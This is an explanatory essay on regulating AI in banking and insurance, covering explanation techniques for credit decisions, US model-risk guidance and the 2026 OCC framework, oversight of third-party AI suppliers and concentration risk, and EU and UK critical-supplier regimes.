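The two values add up to the gap between her score and the average, and debt accounts for more of it. With 20 inputs, there are over a million combinations of known and unknown facts, so software often estimates the values.

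The figure of 0.19 measures her distance from the average applicant, so paying off her debt would not necessarily raise her score by that amount. The result also doesn't show that debt causes default, that the score was right, or that the model is fair. The table would look the same if her debt were high because lenders have long charged people in her district more. The values also depend on how the bank fills in the unknown facts. If it draws debts at random from all applicants, it will score some very unlikely people, such as a part-time cleaner with a very large mortgage.

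A counterfactual explanation describes the smallest change that would have altered the decision. In an example that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite, a lender tells an applicant that it refused her because she earned £30,000, and that she would have got the loan if she had earned £45,000. Most people would find this more useful than "income: −0.11". But there is usually more than one change that would have altered the decision. The same applicant might also have succeeded with less debt, and the lender chooses which of these true explanations to give her.

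The choice between Shapley values and counterfactuals matters because lenders and insurers generally have to tell a refused applicant the main reasons. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stated in 2022 that lenders must give specific reasons even when they use complex algorithms, and the EU AI Act adds its own right to an explanation. Shapley values rank the reasons but don't show applicants what to change. A counterfactual shows a change that would have led to approval, but it may leave out the most important reason. "Regulating AI in the financial sector" suggests that consumer rules may need to specify what a firm must disclose after a refusal based on AI. This would probably help applicants more than further guidance on explanation techniques.

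The paper also reports the measures European institutions used to explain their models, based on a survey the European Banking Authority published in 2023. Shapley values were the most common, used by 40% of respondents, followed by better documentation of the method (28%), graphical tools (20%) and sensitivity analysis, which means changing an input to see how the output changes (8%). The survey was part of a consultation on models that set capital requirements, so it shows how banks explained models to themselves and their supervisors but provides little information about explanations given to customers.

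### Critics of after-the-fact explanations

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list five limits of these techniques:

- An explanation may misstate what the model actually did.
- A tiny change in the input can produce a very different explanation.
- An explanation that holds for some cases may fail for a wider population.
- Nobody has an agreed measure of whether an explanation is correct or complete.
- A misleading explanation can look plausible.

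Some of the researchers behind this list draw a harsher conclusion. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that firms should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain black-box models. An explanation that matched the model in every case would be equivalent to the model, so a simpler one must be wrong in some cases. Sebastian Bordt and colleagues added in 2022 that explanation techniques fail when the people giving and receiving the explanation have opposing interests. A lender that wants to defend a refusal can choose among techniques and settings, and the applicant has no single true explanation to compare with the one she gets.

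Following Rudin's advice has little downside if interpretable models are just as accurate. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues generally assume that complex models perform better, though they cite a report in which Canada's banking supervisor and the Global Risk Institute caution that this is not always so. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose that a bank should have to justify a complex model by comparing it with simpler ones in a range of scenarios. Rudin could accept this, since a bank whose simple model did equally well could not justify using the complex one.

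They differ when the complex model performs better. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would let a bank use a model that falls short of the explainability standard if it performs "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones, the shortfall is limited and the supervisor takes into account how risky the use is. In return, the bank would have to test often whether the model's outputs stay consistent, monitor it continuously and strengthen its data controls and human oversight. Circuit breakers would stop the model automatically in extreme situations. Where a fault could seriously harm customers or the bank, the bank would have to be ready to withdraw the model quickly.

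Such a waiver is difficult to apply because, if nobody can measure whether an explanation is correct, a supervisor can't easily tell a limited shortfall from a large one. The benefits and harms also fall on different people. A more accurate model saves the bank money and gets loans to some people a simpler model would have refused, but an applicant it wrongly refuses doesn't get a reason she could contest. A circuit breaker works well if scores collapse overnight, but it is unlikely to trip when a model has been slightly unfair to one group for years.

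The proposal for regulatory capital is more convincing. Some banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold, and lower risk estimates let them hold less. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that authorities permit complex AI models only for certain risks and exposures, or apply a stricter output floor, which is a minimum set as a share of what the standard formula would require. The international Basel III rules set this floor at 72.5%, so if the formula gives €100 million, a bank must hold at least €72.5 million whatever its own models estimate. A floor of, say, 85% would leave the bank less to gain from a model that understates risk. The supervisor could enforce it without understanding the model, but has no equally simple way to protect applicants who are refused loans or insurance.

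Large language models make all of this harder. Some write out their reasoning step by step before they answer, but Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that these steps may not reflect how the model reached its conclusion. A bank that copied them into a refusal letter could be giving the applicant a plausible but false explanation.

### The American guidance of 2026

Both FSI papers draw on 2011 guidance about model risk from the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. For example, Crisanto and colleagues cite its advice to offset a model's uncertainty with human judgement or other models. On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 guidance. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models and its handbook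 on model risk. The 2025 FSI paper had used that handbook as its example of a rule that a model's explainability should suit its use.

The new guidance still covers development, validation, monitoring and governance. It defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into quantitative estimates, so the guidance applies to the invented bank's scoring model. But the agencies expect it to be relevant mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they promise not to criticise a bank for not following it.

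They also left out generative and agentic AI, on the grounds that both are new and changing fast. This conflicts with the recommendation that model risk rules should cover every type of model, and the exclusion is hard to apply in practice. Suppose the invented bank has a language model read payslips and pass each applicant's income to the scoring model. The guidance covers the scoring model but not the language model. If the language model mistakes weekly pay for monthly pay, the scoring model will work as validated but refuse an applicant it should have approved.

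Banks must still manage the risks of tools that the guidance excludes. Roval AI's blog post *SR 26-2 lands* quotes a footnote under which a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for these tools. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, likewise argued that banks must address the risks. By June regulators had started to ask about AI in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reported in September that the umbrella group for state agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, had published questions and risk tiers for examiners.

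In April the agencies also said they would soon issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including the kinds they had left out. On 9 July, the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned, and there has been no clear sign of it since.

Meanwhile, acting on its own, the OCC issued a framework for its examiners on 4 November. Its title, *Super Intelligence* (2026), is a recent executive order's name for AI. The framework mainly concerns generative and agentic AI, and the uses it covers include credit decisions. The OCC (2026) suggests classifying a use by how much harm a failure could do and how much power the bank gives the AI, rather than by how advanced the technology is. A simple agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. The OCC also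 agrees with Crisanto et al. (2024) that AI is not a separate category of risk.

The OCC's framework is stricter on human oversight than the 2024 paper. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a human on the loop is someone who actively monitors the system and has the practical ability to step in. An annual review could count as human-on-the-loop oversight under the paper's definition, but not under the OCC's. However, Morrison Foerster notes that the framework sets no requirements for banks. If an examiner finds loan officers confirming a generative model's refusals at a rate of one a minute, the framework gives the examiner good questions to ask, but the bank has not broken any rule in it. The bank's existing legal duties, such as giving applicants the reasons for a refusal, still apply.

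## Overseeing outside AI suppliers and new kinds of lender

The invented bank in the underwriting example trained its own credit model, so it had the code, the data and the people who built the model. A bank that buys AI from a third-party provider, an outside company that supplies models, data or computing, may have none of these. Crisanto and colleagues describe three ways to buy AI. The supplier can provide a model that the bank adapts, use its own AI to process the bank's data, or sell a model's output, such as a score, for the bank to use in its own model.

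### How far banks depend on suppliers

"Regulating AI in the financial sector" acknowledges that nobody has authoritative data on how much financial institutions rely on outside AI suppliers, so it combines several surveys. In one from 2023, 78% of 1,240 organisations in 87 jurisdictions used third-party AI models, and 53% used only third-party models. But the respondents came from many industries, and an organisation that had bought one minor tool counted the same as one that couldn't operate without its supplier. A survey of small and mid-sized American financial institutions is more relevant, but it dates from 2020. It found that 20% had no in-house credit modelling staff and paid an outside company to do the work.

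The paper also cites Stanford's count of foundation models released between 2019 and 2023, in which Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI owned 97 of the 163, or 60%. The count treats every model equally, whether or not any bank has used it. Training costs are better evidence that banks will keep buying models from outside suppliers. Stanford estimated that training cost about $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and $191 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and few banks could justify spending that much on a model of their own.

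In British surveys, outside suppliers accounted for 39% of the AI systems that financial firms reported in 2026, up from 33% in 2024 and 17% in 2022 (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). Among the systems that firms rated most important, the share rose from 35% to 53% in two years. 凤凰网 reports that three suppliers hold 79% of the firms' cloud and computing relationships.

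These shares describe the heaviest users better than the typical firm, because ten firms reported 43% of all the systems. The shares may also understate dependence on outside suppliers. Authorities complained in the Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) that some firms call a bought model "internally developed" once they have modified it.

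### What a bank must do with a bought model

A bank's board and senior management are as responsible for a bought model as for one built in-house. Authorities expect the bank to choose its supplier by a proper process and to validate the model to the same standard as its own. The contract should oblige the supplier to provide test results, a statement of the model's limits and assumptions, and evidence that the model suits the bank's purpose. Authorities typically expect the supplier to keep monitoring the model and correct it when necessary. Some jurisdictions want a clause that lets the supervisor audit the supplier.

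Trade secrets make it harder for banks to check the AI models they buy. A supplier's code and design are what it has to sell, and if it showed them to every customter, competitors might soon copy them. Crisanto and colleagues worry that forced disclosure would discourage companies from developing AI, and they note that regulations let banks validate bought models differently from their own. A bank can rely more on sensitivity analysis, for example by raising an applicant's stated income in steps of £1,000 and checking that the score never falls. It can also benchmark the model by running 5,000 past loans through both the bought model and a simple one of its own, then investigating the cases where they disagree.

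The bank can run both tests without the code, but they show only how the model behaves on the cases the bank tries. The bank still doesn't know what data the supplier used for training. If the supplier trained the model on some of the same 5,000 loans, the results will look better than they should. The supplier may also update the model a month later, and the bank then has to test it again. It would therefore be worth having a contract that requires the supplier to give notice of updates.

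Firms find this difficult. Wraight reports that in the 2026 British survey, 24% of respondents had deep knowledge of their third-party systems, compared with 77% for systems they had built themselves. About 81% relied on contracts and suppliers' assurances. The most common governance difficulty, named by 54%, was applying model risk principles to suppliers' models.

The Financial Stability Board points out that pre-trained models often come without a formal agreement, as when a bank downloads one that anyone may use. The bank then can't demand test results from anyone.

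### Dividing responsibility by control

Technology firms that sell AI propose to divide responsibility according to what each side controls, as cloud companies and their customers already do. The supplier would have to document how it develops the foundation model, and the bank would answer to the supervisor for how it retrains and uses the model. The EU AI Act already contains part of this arrangement. Since August 2025, it has required developers of general-purpose models to provide documentation to companies that build AI systems on those models.

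Crisanto and colleagues accept that this may be enough to judge whether a model is sound, because a bank can compare the model's predictions with what its own borrowers later do. They doubt that it is enough for customers. If a refusal depends mostly on the foundation model rather than the bank's adjustments, the bank may be unable to explain it adequately. Customers would probably blame the bank whether it built the model or bought it. Making the supplier explain its part to customers would require authorities to identify and oversee suppliers, a much bigger step than dividing up the paperwork.

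Another difficulty is that some faults come from both the supplier's model and the way the bank uses it. Suppose a foundation model reads bank statements well in English but makes more mistakes in Polish, and a bank uses it in a district with many Polish speakers. The supplier can say it documented the weakness, and the bank can say it followed the instructions. Dividing responsibility works only if someone is also responsible for testing the model in the setting where it is used, and only the bank can do that.

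### How ten careful banks can fail together

Most authorities oversee AI suppliers indirectly, by making each financial firm responsible for its own suppliers. This approach can miss a danger to the whole financial system even when every firm does its job.

Suppose ten banks use ten different suppliers, each with a 1% chance of failing in any year. If the failures are independent, so that one doesn't change the chance of another, the probability that all ten suppliers fail in the same year is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰. If the banks share one such supplier, the probability that they all lose the service is 1%, and they lose it at the same moment. Each bank faces a 1% risk in both cases, so a bank that examined its own supplier thoroughly would not see the difference, and neither would a supervisor who read the banks' reports one at a time.

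Sharing a supplier doesn't increase the average number of banks that lose their service, which is 0.1 a year either way. With ten separate suppliers, at least one bank loses its service in 9.6% of years, compared with 1% for a shared supplier. Authorities worry about the shared supplier because its failure affects all ten banks at once, whereas customers of a single affected bank can use the other nine. A large supplier may also be more reliable than a small one. If the shared supplier's annual risk of failure were only 0.1%, each bank would be less likely to lose its service than with a separate supplier, but all ten would still be vastly more likely to lose service together than with independent suppliers.

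The ten suppliers may not be independent, because they may all rent computing from the same cloud company. If that company has a 0.1% yearly chance of a failure that stops them all, the probability of a joint failure is at least 0.1%, which is 10¹⁷ times the figure for independent suppliers. Switching from one of the ten to another would give a bank almost no protection against such a failure. In October 2025 a cloud outage hit many financial firms, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. Even without an outage, a faulty software update from a shared supplier could make many firms' trading systems miscalculate risk at the same time.

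### Direct oversight in the EU and the UK

Direct oversight lets an authority supervise the supplier itself. Crisanto and colleagues argue that banks may not be able to see how a supplier manages its risks, and that checks on individual firms may miss how one supplier's failure would affect the whole system. The second point comes from *Safeguarding operational resilience* (2022), by Prenio and Fernando Restoy, the FSI's chair. They also cite *Managing cloud risk* (2023), by T Y Koh and Prenio, on banks moving their core work to the cloud. This is relevant to AI because the largest AI suppliers are also large cloud companies and deliver their models through their own clouds.

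The paper recommends direct oversight cautiously. It says that concentration "strengthens the argument" for it, depending on the legal powers available, and that some jurisdictions may find the case increasingly clear. It doesn't say which suppliers an authority should oversee, or whether they should include companies that make models but own no cloud infrastructure.

The EU had already passed the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025 and lets the three European supervisory authorities (for banking, insurance and securities) designate critical technology suppliers. The authorities started from the registers in which financial firms list their technology contracts, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). They then considered how important each supplier was to the financial system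 and how easily firms could replace it, as PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* explains. One of the three authorities leads oversight of each designated supplier.

The first list, published on 18 November 2025, had 19 companies. They include the European arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM, Bloomberg and Tata Consultancy Services, according to National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector*. Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) describes them as providers of cloud services, data centres, networks and technology made for finance. This description has no category for specialist AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

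Britain took longer to bring these suppliers under direct oversight. In 2021 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee concluded that reliance on a few cloud and other critical suppliers could threaten stability without more direct oversight (HM Treasury, 2024). Parliament passed a law allowing this in 2023, and the regulators' rules took effect in January 2025, but they applied to no supplier until the Treasury designated one. It named the first four in July 2026: Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. On 17 November it added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, according to *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026).

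None of the nine is a specialist AI developer either, although Parliament's Treasury Committee had urged the Treasury to designate AI as well as cloud providers, as FIN's *Government announces first critical third party designations* (2026) reports. Amazon, Google and Microsoft make AI models, and a bank that uses another company's model through one of their clouds also depends on a designated supplier. But the oversight covers only the resilience of critical services, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). British regulators can check whether Google Cloud would recover quickly from an outage, but the regime isn't designed for checking whether a model running on it wrongly rejects applicants.

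The EU and Britain now have a way to deal with one of the two problems in the 2024 paper, a shared supplier that stops working. Their regimes don't help a bank with the other, explaining a bought model to a customer.

### Cost, legal reach and foreign suppliers

Direct oversight costs money, because an authority needs people who understand a supplier well enough to question it. Authorities told the Financial Stability Board that merely collecting data on AI takes a lot of resources, and that AI suppliers outside financial regulation are hard to monitor. Britain limits the cost by designating few companies. Wraight reports that the government expects the number to stay small, though the law sets no maximum. Designating few companies is sensible for cloud computing, where a few companies dominate, but it could leave out a smaller supplier whose model many lenders use for the same decision.

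Banks may also become complacent if they think the regulator has checked a supplier for them. British regulators have tried to prevent this by stating that designation isn't authorisation, and that firms remain responsible for due diligence and contingency plans. Direct oversight therefore adds to indirect oversight rather than replacing it.

Limits on legal reach are harder to fix. The first four British designations apply to European subsidiaries of American companies, but the parent companies do much of the engineering. Britain and the EU have agreed to share information, but neither can order an American parent to redesign its systems. The British government has since sought wider powers. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes a clause tabled in October that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Such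 a power would be easier for Parliament to grant than for officials to use against a company with no staff or assets in Britain.

A foreign government can also cut off a reliable supplier. In June 2026 the United States restricted access to Anthropic's most advanced models, and White House officials signalled "zero chance" of a British exemption, according to Koopman (2026), in *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*. Lawfare reported that the models returned on 1 July. British supervisors could not have prevented the interruption by inspecting Anthropic, and a backup model from another American company might have been subject to a similar order.

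The trade body techUK argues that British finance doesn't need to own its technology as long as it has control and choice. That is reasonable if a bank can switch suppliers in practice. A bank can keep that choice open by using an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download. It can run the model on its own computers, where no supplier can turn it off, but must then secure and maintain it itself.

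### What authorities can't yet measure

An authority can't choose the right suppliers to oversee unless it knows which firms depend on which suppliers. The Financial Stability Board's *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) identified supplier concentration as a way AI could increase systemic risk, and the Board then asked its members how they monitored such risks. Authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation replied.

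The results, published in October 2025, show that most authorities collect data on how firms use AI, but few can tell which uses matter. They rely mainly on surveys, most of them voluntary. Fewer than half collect data every year, and none does so more often. The surveys generally leave out AI suppliers. A few authorities ask which AI services are critical, but they tend to accept the firms' own assessments. The Board found little evidence that any had studied in depth how easily firms could replace a supplier.

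An authority needs to know about criticality and ease of replacement to tell apart the two cases in the ten-bank example, because a count of third-party systems would be ten whether the banks had ten suppliers or one. It would also need to look at the suppliers' own suppliers. The Financial Stability Board describes a chain with five layers: chips, computing, training data, foundation models and the applications that people use. Chips are the most concentrated layer, and most banks have no contract with the companies that make them.

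The Board suggests better measures, such as the number of critical AI services that depend on one supplier, the cost and time needed to switch suppliers, and the share of the financial sector's assets held by firms that use third-party AI in critical operations. Banks could supply much of this data from registers they already keep. The EU chose its 19 suppliers from such registers, so the method works at least for technology in general.

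### Fintech lenders and banking-as-a-service

Fintechs (technology-based financial companies) and the largest technology companies also lend. Crisanto and colleagues report that non-bank lenders with digital business models are said to have used AI for longer than banks. These lenders often judge applicants by alternative data, meaning information outside the usual credit records. Many are subject to different rules from banks, which may be justified because their activities create different risks. For example, a lender that takes no deposits can't lose depositors' savings, but its unfair refusals harm applicants as much as a bank's do.

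A technology company can also lend to the public while supplying banks with the cloud services and AI they use to compete with it. "Regulating AI in the financial sector" recommends that authorities check whether the rules for such lenders meet the expectations in general AI laws. A general law has an advantage over financial regulation here, because the EU AI Act's rules on credit scoring cover a lender whether or not it is a bank.

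Responsibility is least clear in banking-as-a-service, in which a bank provides loans through another company's website or app. The bank typically makes the credit decision, but the other company deals with the customer and may be outside financial regulation. Insurance has similar arrangements, such as cover that a technology company sells with another product.

Suppose a woman applies for a loan in a shopping app. The app sends her details to a bank, the bank runs them through a model it bought from a supplier, and the app shows her a refusal. The app's staff don't know the reason, the bank has never dealt with her, and the supplier doesn't know she applied. The paper concludes that it is unclear who must make sure she gets an explanation, and recommends only that authorities assess whether their rules need changing.

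A more specific rule seems possible. The bank could be responsible for providing the reasons, since it made the decision, and the app for passing them on and telling her how to challenge them. The bank would then have to buy only models whose suppliers gave it enough information to explain a refusal.
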